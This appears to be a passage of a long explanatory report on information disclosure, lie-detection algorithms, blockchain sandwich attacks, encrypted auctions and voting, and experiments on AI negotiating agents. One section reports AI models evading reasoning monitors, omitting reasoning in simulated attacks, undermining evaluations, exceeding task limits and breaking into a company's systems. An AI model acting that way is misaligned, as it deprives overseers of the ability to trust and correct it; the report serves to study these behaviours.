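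People make the same mistake outside the laboratory. Film studios have sometimes released weak films without showing them to critics first. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found in 2012 that these films earned roughly 10% to 30% more in American cinemas than similar films that critics had seen, even though audiences could have inferred that the studio expected bad reviews. Because studios choose which films to hold back, this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

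More careful reasoners would probably complete much of the unravelling, and they wouldn't need to be very clever. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, receivers guessed too generously when they did not regularly learn the true numbers, but became more sceptical with repeated feedback. A program that recorded silent senders' true numbers would lower its guess to their average. The silent senders with the best numbers would then start to reveal them, and the unravelling would continue without anyone working through the whole argument in advance.

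Software would also be harder to confuse. In a related experiment, the same three researchers required senders to tell the truth but let them make their reports needlessly complicated. Senders did this more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made mistakes working out the answer. A program can do the arithmetic without error, but it might still not account for why the sender made the report so complicated.

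Careful reasoning can't overcome the other barriers to unravelling, such as the cost of proof. But a job applicant who says nothing about an illness is now partly protected because some employers don't think hard about her silence. If employers' agents always inferred illness from silence, she would lose that protection even if no law or custom changed.

### Asking an algorithm who is lying

People rarely accuse one another of lying, partly because they are bad at spotting lies and a false accusation can harm both sides. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, tested whether software would change this. They asked people online to write one true and one false statement about their plans, with a bonus for a convincing lie, and trained a language model on 1,536 of these statements to tell the two apart. The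 model was right 67% of the time. It recognised 81% of the lies but also classified 47% of the true statements as lies.

Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were false, that a correct judgment would earn them 50p, and that an accusation could cost the author money. The researchers randomly divided the judges into four equal groups.

| Access to the algorithm | Judges who accused the author | Correct judgments |
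|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 46% |
| Could request a prediction, but never received it | 23% | 48% |
| Could buy a prediction for 5p | 32% | 51% |
| Received a prediction automatically | 30% | 56% |

Only about a third of those who could request a prediction did so, although it was a good bargain. Following the algorithm would have raised a judge's chance of being right from about a half to two thirds, a gain worth about 8p. Those who bought a prediction mostly followed it. When the algorithm classified a statement as a lie, 85% of buyers accused the author, compared with 40% of those who received the same prediction without asking. The buyers don't seem to have been unusually suspicious. In the group whose requests the researchers blocked, those who had asked for a prediction accused authors somewhat more often than those who hadn't, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

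Toulouse School of Economics' *What lies beneath* (2023) adds that people who used the algorithm made more false accusations but let far fewer lies pass. An earlier version of the research, *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (2023), finds in simulations that judges would accuse more than half of all authors if 90% of judges consulted the algorithm.

In that simulation, as in the experiment, half the statements are lies, which is probably far more than in everyday life. If only 100 statements in 1,000 were lies, an algorithm with the same error rates would catch 81 of them and wrongly flag about 420 honest ones, so about five out of six flags would be false. Judges who followed the flags as readily as the buyers did would do much more harm than good. A more accurate algorithm would reduce this problem, and the one in the experiment used a language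 model from 2018.

In the model of imperfect lie detection described earlier, a dealer responds to a weak detector by lying more often, and the customers gain nothing. The people who wrote the statements in this experiment couldn't respond that way, because they had no chance to practise against the algorithm. The task took each judge about four minutes, so von Schenk and colleagues warn that they couldn't observe effects that build up slowly.

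The bargaining and disclosure experiments were also short and involved small sums. The factory and Norwegian tax-record studies had higher stakes and lasted longer, but the researchers still saw only what people did or said about themselves. A sender who stayed silent may have reasoned well about the receiver or may just have disliked revealing a low number, and the choice doesn't show which. Given time, people also find new ways to hide. Bernstein's workers complained that their curtains kept them from seeing managers approach, and soon began leaving by the back and sides so that any movement at the front would warn them of a visitor.

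### Life with a working lie detector

Hanson and the economist David Friedman have considered what would happen once people had adapted to cheap, reliable lie detectors. Hanson expects that refusing to wear one would amount to admitting that you planned to lie, which is another case of unravelling. Asking someone to wear one would mean admitting that you didn't trust them, but he notes that people already admit this fairly often.

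Friedman thinks the devices would make society richer. A buyer still couldn't be sure that a supplier's goods were sound, but would know whether the supplier believed they were. Inside a firm, less information would be lost because employees would be less able to tell managers only what the managers wanted to hear. The factory Bernstein studied suggests that this second benefit depends on the managers. The workers there had good information and good reasons to keep it to themselves, and a lie detector would not have made them volunteer it.

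Friedman also sees dangers. Torture would become more effective, because the torturer could tell when the victim was speaking the truth, and the public might object to it less if innocent suspects could clear themselves just by saying so. Governments might find it easier to collect taxes and harder to mislead voters, so he can't say whether they would grow or shrink. He expects that friends and relatives would never ask one another certain questions. That would be a new form of Nagel's reticence, which now consists of leaving things unmentioned.

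Both economists expect lie detectors to reward self-deception. A politician who has talked himself into believing what he says will pass a test of whether he believes it. Hanson predicts an arms race between such people and better detectors. Inspecting an AI agent might catch some self-deception if it showed how the agent formed a belief as well as what the belief was. But the agent's developer could also train it to hold convenient beliefs sincerely, and could do so more systematically than any politician could deceive himself.

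Friedman suggests looking for evidence in societies whose members believed that a false oath would kill them, such as the Comanche. If almost everyone believed this, an oath would have worked much like a lie detector for anyone who agreed to swear one. But unlike an agent whose files others can read, a Comanche could refuse to swear and could keep his unspoken thoughts private.

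## Software in use that exposes plans or hides them

People who use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, may have to show strangers what they are about to do. On Ethereum, one of the largest, an order to buy or sell traditionally went first to a public waiting area called the mempool. It stayed there until one of the computers put it into a block, a batch of transactions that take effect in a fixed sequence. While it waited, anyone could read what the trader was buying, how much she would spend and the worst price she would accept.

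Trading bots watch for orders they can profit from. This is the closest existing example of a market where agents can read one another's plans, though only one order at a time.

### A trade with a bot on either side

Many blockchain trades go through a pool, a program that holds two assets and sets the price by a formula. Under the most common formula, each trade must leave the number of coins times the number of dollars unchanged, ignoring fees. Suppose a pool holds 100 coins and $200,000, so the product is 20 million. A user who pays in $10,000 raises the dollars to 210,000. The coins must then fall to 95.24, so she receives 4.76.

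A bot that sees her order coming can buy before her and sell straight after, which traders call a sandwich attack.

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Coins in the pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 100 | |
| Bot buys with $10,000 | 210,000 | 95.24 | 4.76 coins |
| User buys with $10,000 | 220,000 | 90.91 | 4.33 coins |
| Bot sells its 4.76 coins | 209,050 | 95.67 | $10,950 |

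The bot earns about $950 without having to estimate what the coin is worth, and the user gets 9% fewer coins than she would have otherwise.

Users can protect themselves by setting a minimum, so that the order fails if they would receive less. But the bot can read this minimum, which is in effect the user's reservation value. If she sets it at 4.6 coins, the bot can spend only about $3,570 ahead of her order instead of $10,000. She then gets exactly 4.6 coins and the bot earns about $360. A higher minimum would save her more, but ordinary price movements would also make her order fail more often.

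### Who profits from a visible order

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) started the systematic study of these bots. It found bots competing for the same opportunities by offering higher fees for an earlier place in the block. In one contest, two bots raised the fee rate by about 15% in under two seconds. Some of the profits came from other people's mistakes. In November 2018, for example, a trader offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typo, and a bot took the offer.

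The researchers estimated that bots had earned at least $6 million from one narrow kind of trade, which made a gain in every asset involved. They also coined the term "miner extractable value" for what the people who assemble blocks (miners, on Ethereum until 2022) can earn by choosing the order of transactions. If those earnings were large enough, miners would have a reason to rewrite past blocks and take the profits for themselves, so visible orders could endanger the ledger as well as the traders.

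Bots that watch the market also do some good by correcting prices. A pool's price changes only when somebody trades with it, so traders have to notice when it differs from prices elsewhere and correct it. Many of the bots that Daian and colleagues studied made money from such differences.

Cointelegraph's *Exclusive data from EigenPhi reveals that sandwich attacks on Ethereum have waned* reports more than 95,000 sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025, which cost traders around $60 million a year. The attackers' profit margin was only about 5%, because most of the money went to the firms that assembled the blocks. When every bot can read the same order, the bots bid against one another for the places just before and after it.

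Ethereum occasionally discards a block after publishing it, which exposes any private orders inside. Some of these orders then appear in the mempool, where many bots can see them, while others are visible only to the few bots that examine discarded blocks. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median attack on an order in the mempool earned one cent after fees, compared with $37 for an order that never appeared there. An agent gains more from information that others can't read, although the victim loses money either way.

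### Hiding orders from the crowd

Attackers on Ethereum took nearly $10 million a month at the start of the year Cointelegraph describes and about $2.5 million a month by the end, even though trading increased. One likely reason is that users stopped showing their orders. According to Heimbach and colleagues, the publicly visible share of Ethereum trades in these pools fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% in mid-2026. They also cite a finding that 40% of sandwich victims switched to private channels within 60 days.

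A private order skips the mempool and goes to a builder, usually through a relay service. Builders are firms that assemble whole blocks and bid to have theirs chosen. The user no longer has to worry about every bot on the network seeing her order, but she has to trust her wallet software, the relay service and the builder, all of which may be able to read it.

She also has few builders to choose from. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but two together had 87.7% by September 2024. The researchers examined about 164,000 streams of orders and identified 75 that went disproportionately to particular builders. These 75 supplied about 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. A new builder needs such orders to win blocks, but traders prefer to send them to builders that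 already win. Once the largest builders were established, however, their market share no longer depended closely on exclusive orders. Zhang and colleagues therefore blame the design of the market more than the private orders.

Private channels also leak. Heimbach and colleagues searched six blockchains from July 2023 to June 2026 for sandwich attacks on supposedly protected orders.

| Blockchain | How it protects orders | Attacks | Attackers' profit after fees |
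|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | Sends them only to the next few block producers | 28.0 million | $345.2 million |
| Tron | Shows them publicly, but processes them in order of arrival | 38,567 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | Lets users send them privately | 30,607 | $254,566 |
| Base | Sends them to a single operator | 1,889 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum | Sends them to a single operator | None | None |
| Monad | Sends them only to the next few block producers | None | None |

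The figures include only bots that attacked at least 100 times and usually made a profit, so they miss occasional attackers. Counts also depend on accurate records of which orders were private. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025), by Davide Mancino and Davide Rezzoli, reports 2,932 attacks on private Ethereum orders in November and December 2024, costing the victims about $409,000. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer in those months, and think gaps in the data made some public orders look private. Even so, private orders on Ethereum were clearly safer than public ones, which bots attacked about 1.8 million times over the three years.

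Some of the leaks on Ethereum probably came from services that show users' orders to selected traders. The traders bid for the right to trade immediately after the user, which need not harm her, and she receives part of the proceeds. One service publishes a few details of each order under a scrambled identifier. Another mixes real orders with decoys and removes the most sensitive settings. If a wallet sends the same order to both, a bot can match the identifiers, pick out the real order and combine the details, learning more than either service intended to reveal. About 28% of the victims whom the researchers could trace to any such service had orders with both, though this doesn't prove how the attackers learned of the orders.

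On Base, a bot seems to have attacked orders without seeing them, by predicting when they would come. Three wallets bought a new token more than 230 times in all, spending a similar sum about every two minutes. The bot bought shortly before the next purchase was due and sold afterwards. Only 51% of its attacks were profitable, a far lower share than for bots that could see their victims' orders, but the wallets' regular buying evidently gave it some useful information.

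Solana's experience suggests that closing one leak may not help for long. In early 2024, half of the attacks took place in blocks from producers whose blocks contained unusually many attacks. Organisations that had directed funds to these producers stopped doing so, and the producers' share of attacks was down to 2% by the end of the study. There were still about 20,000 attacks a day, but the victims were now concentrated among the users of a few trading applications. Heimbach and colleagues can't say whether those applications leaked orders or just attracted people who traded in small, easily manipulated pools.

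### Fixing the sequence before anyone can read it

Encryption could keep an order secret from the builder as well. The user encrypts her order, and nobody decrypts it until the network has fixed the sequence of the encrypted orders. As *SoK* (2026), a review of one family of blockchain designs, explains, a bot can get ahead of a pending order only if it knows what the order contains before the sequence is final. This works much like the locked bid box in public purchasing, which stays shut until nobody can change a bid.

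Designers usually split the decryption key among a group, so that a set number of members must cooperate to decrypt any orders. Those members could sell a bot's owner early access to the orders. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) points out that the damage depends on how long the key lasts. If the members sell a long-lived key once, the buyer can read every order until the group replaces it, whereas a key that works for only one batch exposes only that batch.

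Encryption also doesn't stop attacks that do not depend on seeing a victim's order, and *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) argues that it can make some of them easier. The paper studies perpetual futures, contracts whose regular payments depend on market prices. A trader who holds such a contract might push a price up or down to increase the payments he receives. Other traders could normally notice and profit by pushing the price back, but they can't respond in time if his orders stay encrypted.

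### An auction without an auctioneer

Multiparty computation goes further than these schemes by letting several parties compute a joint result without anyone decrypting the individual inputs. Its first large practical use was an auction among Danish sugar-beet farmers in January 2008, which Peter Bogetoft and colleagues described in 2009.

Danisco, Denmark's only sugar processor, bought beets under contracts that set how much each farmer could deliver. After the European Union cut its support for sugar, the farmers needed a way to trade these contracts so that production could move to the farms where it was most profitable. They did not want Danisco to run the auction, because a farmer's bids would show how profitable beets were for her, and Danisco could use that in later negotiations. Paying an outside firm to run it would have been expensive.

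The solution was to split each bid into pieces. Suppose a farmer wants to buy 20 tonnes at a certain price. Her computer picks two random numbers, say 57 and −81, and then a third, 44, that brings the sum to 20. It sends one number to each of three servers, and no server can learn anything about her bid from its number alone. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the farmers. The sum of the three totals is the farmers' total demand at that price, although no server has seen what any one farmer wanted.

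The Danish system used a more elaborate way of splitting the numbers, which let the servers test whether demand exceeded supply at a given price without revealing either figure. The farmers could bid at about 4,000 possible prices, so around a dozen of these tests were enough to find the price where supply and demand matched. Danisco, the growers' association and the research project each controlled one server. None of them could read the bids alone, but any two together could have. About 1,200 farmers took part, the computation ran for roughly half an hour, and contracts for about 25,000 tonnes were traded.

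A system like this would have protected Clara in the land auction, because no clerk could have shown her bid to Dan. It would also have kept both bidders' values from the seller. But it wouldn't help Ana and Ben complete every sale that would benefit them both, because it uses whatever numbers people enter, and Ben could still understate his limit to get a lower price. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would therefore still apply. The 1,200 farmers each had little influence on the price, and so little reason to misstate what the contracts were worth to them.

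### Proving that a secret works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a wine merchant has a secret method of telling a famous vintage from a forgery, and a collector doubts that it works. The collector pours one glass of each. Out of her sight, he tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the glasses, then asks her whether he did. If she were guessing, she would be right half the time, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. So after twenty correct answers, he can be practically certain that she can tell the wines apart. He still knows nothing about how she does it, because he already knew every answer she gave. Cryptographers have devised similar tests for mathematical statements, such as the claim that an encrypted bid is no higher than the bidder's deposit.

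Such proofs don't fully solve the problem of selling an idea. Stephenson and colleagues note that a buyer learns only about the properties he thinks to ask about. In their example, he sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little petrol, assumes he is buying a forklift, and receives an elephant. The fact that something is possible can also be a valuable secret. During the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends.

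### Checking a count without getting a receipt

Some voting systems use zero-knowledge proofs to let voters check the count without being able to prove to anyone else how they voted. ElectionGuard, free software that Microsoft launched in 2019, comes close to achieving this.

The voting machine encrypts the voter's choices and gives her a code that identifies the encrypted ballot. She then decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine reveals how it encrypted her choices, so that anyone can check whether it recorded them correctly. That ballot doesn't count, and she votes again. If she casts it, the machine reveals nothing. Because the machine has to commit to an encrypted ballot before she decides, it can't misrecord votes only on the ballots that nobody will check.

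After the election, officials publish all the encrypted ballots, and a voter can look for her code among them. Software adds up the votes while they are still encrypted, and a group of trustees decrypts only the totals. Zero-knowledge proofs show that no ballot contained extra votes and that the trustees reported the totals correctly. Her code proves that her ballot is in the count, but a vote buyer can't use it to find out whom she chose, as long as the machine doesn't reveal the random numbers it used for encryption.

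American officials have tried ElectionGuard in small pilots, starting with a local election in Fulton, Wisconsin, in 2020. Estonia has used a different system on a much larger scale. Its citizens have been able to vote online since 2005, and just over half of the votes in the 2023 parliamentary election were cast online. For a short time after voting, an Estonian can use a phone to see how the server recorded her vote. She could show this to someone buying her vote, but she can vote again later, and only the last vote counts, so the buyer can't be sure what he has bought unless he can also stop her from voting again. Since 2023, several Swiss cantons have offered a limited share of voters online voting with another kind of check.

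Most people don't check their votes; in Estonia, about one online voter in twenty does. That could still be enough to expose large-scale fraud. If someone altered 100 votes at random and each voter had a one-in-twenty chance of checking, the chance that nobody would notice would be about 0.6%. But a voter who finds an error may not be able to prove that she didn't make the mistake herself, and officials may dismiss a handful of complaints.

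The proofs can also be faulty. In 2019 Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found a flaw in the Swiss system that would have let someone in control of it change votes and still produce a proof that passed the official check. If enough trustees worked together, they could decrypt individual ballots, but if all of them must take part, the votes can't be counted when one loses his part of the key. This happened to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which had three trustees and had to repeat its leadership election in 2025.

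Published ballots also have to stay secret, possibly for longer than their encryption lasts. If someone breaks the encryption in thirty years, they could find out how someone voted if they can link that person to a published ballot. Paper ballots without names or numbers don't have this risk.

### An investor that forgets

Stephenson and colleagues propose a way for an investor to examine a whole invention, not just proofs about it, without being able to keep it unless the two sides make a deal. In this arrangement, called an NDAI agreement, each side sends an AI agent into a secure enclave, the sealed hardware described earlier. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and the two negotiate a price within a budget the investor has set. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise, it deletes everything.

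This would avoid Arrow's paradox, because the buyer's agent can know the idea before the buyer does. For the earlier example of an invention worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 without it, the model predicts a price of 70. The inventor and the investor each gain 30 compared with the inventor keeping quiet. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the agents faithfully serve their owners and the enclave is secure enough for the value of the invention.

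They suggest making theft harder by dividing the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that several providers would have to conspire to steal it. Suppose theft requires three providers, each has a 50% chance of being caught, and all three must pay a $10 million penalty if any is caught. They escape detection one time in eight and share the proceeds equally. Each then expects to gain 1/24 of the secret's value and lose $8.75 million in penalties, so stealing is unprofitable if the secret is worth less than $210 million. With a single provider, the limit would be only $10 million. An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit can disclose part of it and withhold the rest.

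That calculation assumes that the providers' chances of being caught are independent and that nobody else can break in. Researchers have published many attacks that extract secrets from commercial enclaves, including some that require physical access to the machine. Manufacturers have fixed some of these flaws, but one flaw in a widely used chip could expose several providers at once. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that hardware weaknesses could undermine the secrecy, and recommend further protection against physical access. An enclave is safer when neither the investor nor anyone who would profit from the idea controls the machine.

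The agents may also make mistakes. In the model, the investor's budget limits how much his agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. With these safeguards, both sides can still gain when errors are fairly large. In one case, on a scale where the best invention is worth 1, the investor's average profit falls to zero at an error size of 0.4 without a budget limit and 0.6 with one. However, errors in the model are unrelated to the invention. If agents misjudge complicated inventions more often, the agreement might work worst for the ideas that are hardest to explain.

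Even if the enclave deletes everything, the investor learns whether there was a deal, and he might exploit that. For instance, he could instruct his agent to refuse any invention that relies on a particular chemical, and learn a little from each refusal. The inventor can reduce this risk by checking the investor's agent beforehand and allowing only one meeting.

### Hiding what an agent knows and hiding the agent

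The Danish servers hid the farmers' bids but not the reasoning behind them. This was enough to protect the farmers because nobody could copy their reasoning from a computer. If an AI agent had bid for a farmer, Danisco might have learned the farmer's limit by reading the agent's instructions or running a copy of it, without breaking the encryption. Encrypted ballots have the same weakness if a vote buyer can run a copy of the agent that filled one in.

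Multiparty computation, encrypted orders and encrypted ballots protect the inputs an agent hands over. To hide the agent as well, its owner would have to keep all of it inside the protected system, including its weights, instructions, memory and source of random numbers. Enclaves can already run large language models, but running one through multiparty computation is still far slower than running it normally. Even full protection would not hide what the agent says and does. Someone who could restart the agent and negotiate with it fifty times would learn much of what they could learn from a copy of it, so the enclave would also have to limit how often others could deal with the agent.

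Ben may not want to hide his whole agent from Ana, because she needs some assurance about how it will behave. An enclave can issue a signed statement that identifies the program it is running without revealing the program's data. Ben could therefore publish his negotiating program, which offers to split the gain equally, and load his £8,000 limit into the enclave privately. This is one way to separate private facts from strategy, as DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested. Publishing the program would reassure Ana if it is short enough for her to read. If it is a language model, she can learn from the statement exactly which model she is dealing with, but not how it will treat her.

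## Experiments with AI agents that know more about each other

The company that built the language model behind Ben's agent has the best view of how the agent makes decisions. It can record the model's reasoning text, measure the activity inside the network and run as many copies as it likes. Ana's agent usually sees only the messages that Ben's agent sends. Researchers who study how agents deal with one another have mostly shown them a little more than these messages, such as the other side's written strategy or price limit, but much less than a developer can see.

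### What developers can see

Reasoning text has been especially useful to people investigating what agents did. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said that a lack of reasoning transcripts would have greatly hampered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026).

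But this source is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, as The Stack noted. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's definition of monitorability, roughly how much incriminating information the reasoning text contains when the model misbehaves. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers both ordinary conditions and tests in which researchers tried to make the model evade monitoring.

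Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether Astra could control its reasoning text. When the text was around 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed instructions to alter it 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. A model that can change its reasoning text on request could presumably also leave out a plan that a reader would object to. In some tests Astra wrote much less when it knew someone was monitoring it, and it wrote no reasoning text in some of its successful simulated attacks.

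OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Astra therefore seems to behave better on the whole, although its reasoning text has become weaker evidence about it. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take its reported design further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all.

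Even frank reasoning text can mislead a reader about what an AI agent will do next. In simulated security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often noted the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them.

Probing uses a model's internal activity rather than its text. Researchers record the numbers inside the network while it gives honest and deceptive answers, and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built such a probe for an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They set it to raise a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary conversations, and it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. They still judged it insufficient as a robust defence. A probe also detects only what its builders trained it to detect. It might show Ana that Ben's agent is lying about his limit, but not what the limit is.

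Developers can also run copies of an AI. OpenAI put Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it produced about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Kovařík and colleagues warned that an AI that can tell a test from the real job may behave well only in the test. OpenAI found cases in which Astra reasoned about how researchers were evaluating it and acted in ways that could undermine the evaluation.

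### What the other side can see

A counterparty normally gets none of this. Developers keep the weights of most leading commercial models private, and they often show customers only a summary of the reasoning text. Ana could still pay to use the model Ben's agent runs on and practise against it. Her copy would tend to behave like his agent but wouldn't have its instructions, which contain his limit.

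Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. When copies of the same model faced each other under the same general instructions, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. So just learning who made Ben's agent would help Ana a little. But the level of patience that the researchers wrote into the instructions explained 90% of the variation that their design produced in the split. Although both sides knew these settings in the experiment, Ana would not know the settings of Ben's agent.

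She would also learn little from her copy about what Ben's agent is ultimately trying to achieve. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that the same cooperative behaviour can have several causes. An agent might help a copy of itself because it values the group's success, or only because the copy happens to share its goals, in which case it would stop if their interests diverged. Perrault and Wilder consider reasoning text rich but sometimes unreliable evidence of such motives, so they prefer to change the incentives and watch what the agent does. They found that different models cooperated for different reasons, and that describing the task differently could change a model's behaviour dramatically. Someone who correctly worked out an agent's motives in one job might therefore be wrong about them in the next.

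### Programs and strategies that agents can read

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code before playing. The programs analyzed the code so poorly that the top three were ones that ignored it and played at random.

Language models are better at predicting what a program will do from its code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested twelve models on 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, asking whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so it was evidently following the logic and not just relying on hints in the names. All the models were worse at predicting programs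 that acted partly at random.

The models in that test are old, and current ones would probably score higher. But the task was easier than reading a rival's code, because the programs came from a public research library and nobody had written them to mislead the model.

In a second experiment, one model, Kimi K2, also wrote the programs. Two agents each wrote a program to play ten rounds, then read each other's programs and tried again, ten times in all. They played either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid, in which taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose two points. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the agents told to deceive used feints. They also tried hardest to exploit their opponents, but didn't substantially outscore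 them. The agents told not to deceive mostly relied on countermeasures and on imitating their opponents.

This suggests that deception gains little when the intended victim can read the other agent's code and rewrite its own. However, the evidence comes from ten runs of each pairing with a single model. The paper also cites an earlier study in which agents trained by trial and error failed to cooperate even though they were transparent to one another.

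Glass replaced the code with documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units of money and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps everything. The dictator's decision may depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles, for a total of 81 decisions.

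| Strategy | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with you | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who share too freely | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.65 |
| Generous | Always share | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 40.43 |

The other four strategies were also conditional and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Selfish came last because every other strategy except Generous read its document and refused to share with it. If dictators couldn't read anything about the recipient, each would do better by taking, and no one could punish them for it.

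This result depends partly on the scoring. Glass assumes that each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so a dictator who shares loses only 0.68 points while the recipient gains 3.43. A strategy therefore comes out ahead by sharing with five others if that leads one more to share with it. If every unit were worth the same, sharing would move money without creating value, and in Glass's model of a population of strategies, Selfish would be as common as each of the three leaders.

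The conditional strategies also conflicted with one another. The coalition takes from Generous for rewarding selfish players, and Chivalry takes from the coalition for mistreating Generous. Glass ran the population model from 2,000 random starting mixtures. Generous nearly disappeared in about 80% of them and survived under Chivalry's protection in the rest. The total payoff was almost the same in both cases. Two agents that can read each other and both favour cooperation may therefore still conflict over how to treat a third.

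A single model judged the games, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated the judging and agreed with 97.5% and 96.3% of its decisions. The small pool of strategies is a more important limitation. Glass notes that no strategy can be best against every possible rival, because somebody could always write one that recognises it and treats it badly. The judge also made cooperation easier. When Mirror met its own copy, sharing and taking were both consistent with the rule, and the judge chose sharing. The judge also carried out whatever the documents required, so no player could publish a kind document and then behave unkindly.

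### Markets where agents know one another's limits

Buyers and sellers mostly hide what a good is worth to them, rather than their strategies. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those values become known, using ten AI models in three kinds of market. In the main tests, separate copies of one model played all the parts, each instructed to gain as much as it could for itself. The researchers varied what each agent knew about the others.

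| Market | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping several goods | Own values | Which goods the other prefers | The other's exact values |
| Bargaining over one item | Own limit | Whether any price would suit both | Both limits |
| Auction | Own limit | Buyers ranked by value, sellers by cost | Everyone's exact limits |

The researchers wrote true figures into the prompts rather than letting the agents inspect one another. An agent with full information therefore knew what a deal was worth to the other side but nothing about how the other side planned to bargain.

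The largest losses came in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price at the same time, without discussion. The auction paired the highest bidder with the seller asking the lowest price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The table shows how much of the possible gain the agents realised.

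| Model | Rankings only | Exact limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with exact limits than with rankings, and only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better. Because the comparison is with rankings, these figures don't measure what agents would lose by giving up complete secrecy.

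The bids and asking prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. If every profitable pair had traded, they would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains. But when agents knew each other's exact limits, sellers in every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers in all but one model bid further below their values. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. Both can see that there are 40 units to divide. The seller asks for 70 and the buyer offers 50, so there is no sale. The damage was greatest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide margin. Where margins were narrow, there was less to divide, and several models completed more trades when they knew the exact limits.

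Ana and Ben could lose sales in the same way, because mutual visibility helped them both only if we assumed an equal split. Their slips of paper allow many equilibrium prices, and two agents who have one chance and can't talk can easily aim at different ones.

In a smaller test with 15 auctions and four models, everyone knew the rankings but only one side learned the exact limits. Telling only the buyers reduced the sellers' share of the gains, and telling only the sellers raised it. When both sides learned the limits, total gains fell for the two GPT models and Grok and rose for Gemini.

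Knowing exact limits did less harm when agents could make counteroffers. In the bargaining test, a buyer and a seller exchanged up to six messages about one item. Erdogan and colleagues scored the result 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. By this measure, Ana and Ben would score 1 at a price of £7,000 but 0.02 at £7,990. With six messages, full information improved the average score for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

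Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17, even though its agents reached a deal every time, up from 80% of the time. Whoever spoke first took most of the gain. Sellers got 98.7% of it when they spoke first and 17.4% when the buyer did.

Whether private knowledge was useful also depended on who spoke first. In the shortest version, one agent named a price and the other accepted or refused. When only the seller knew both limits, it gained more than under coarse information in all ten models if it named the price, but gained nothing extra in nine of them if the buyer did. This fits the theory, in which knowing Ben's limit is worth most to Ana when she can make a final offer. The comparison is imperfect because the uninformed buyer also knew less than under coarse information.

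### When exact values help agents find a trade

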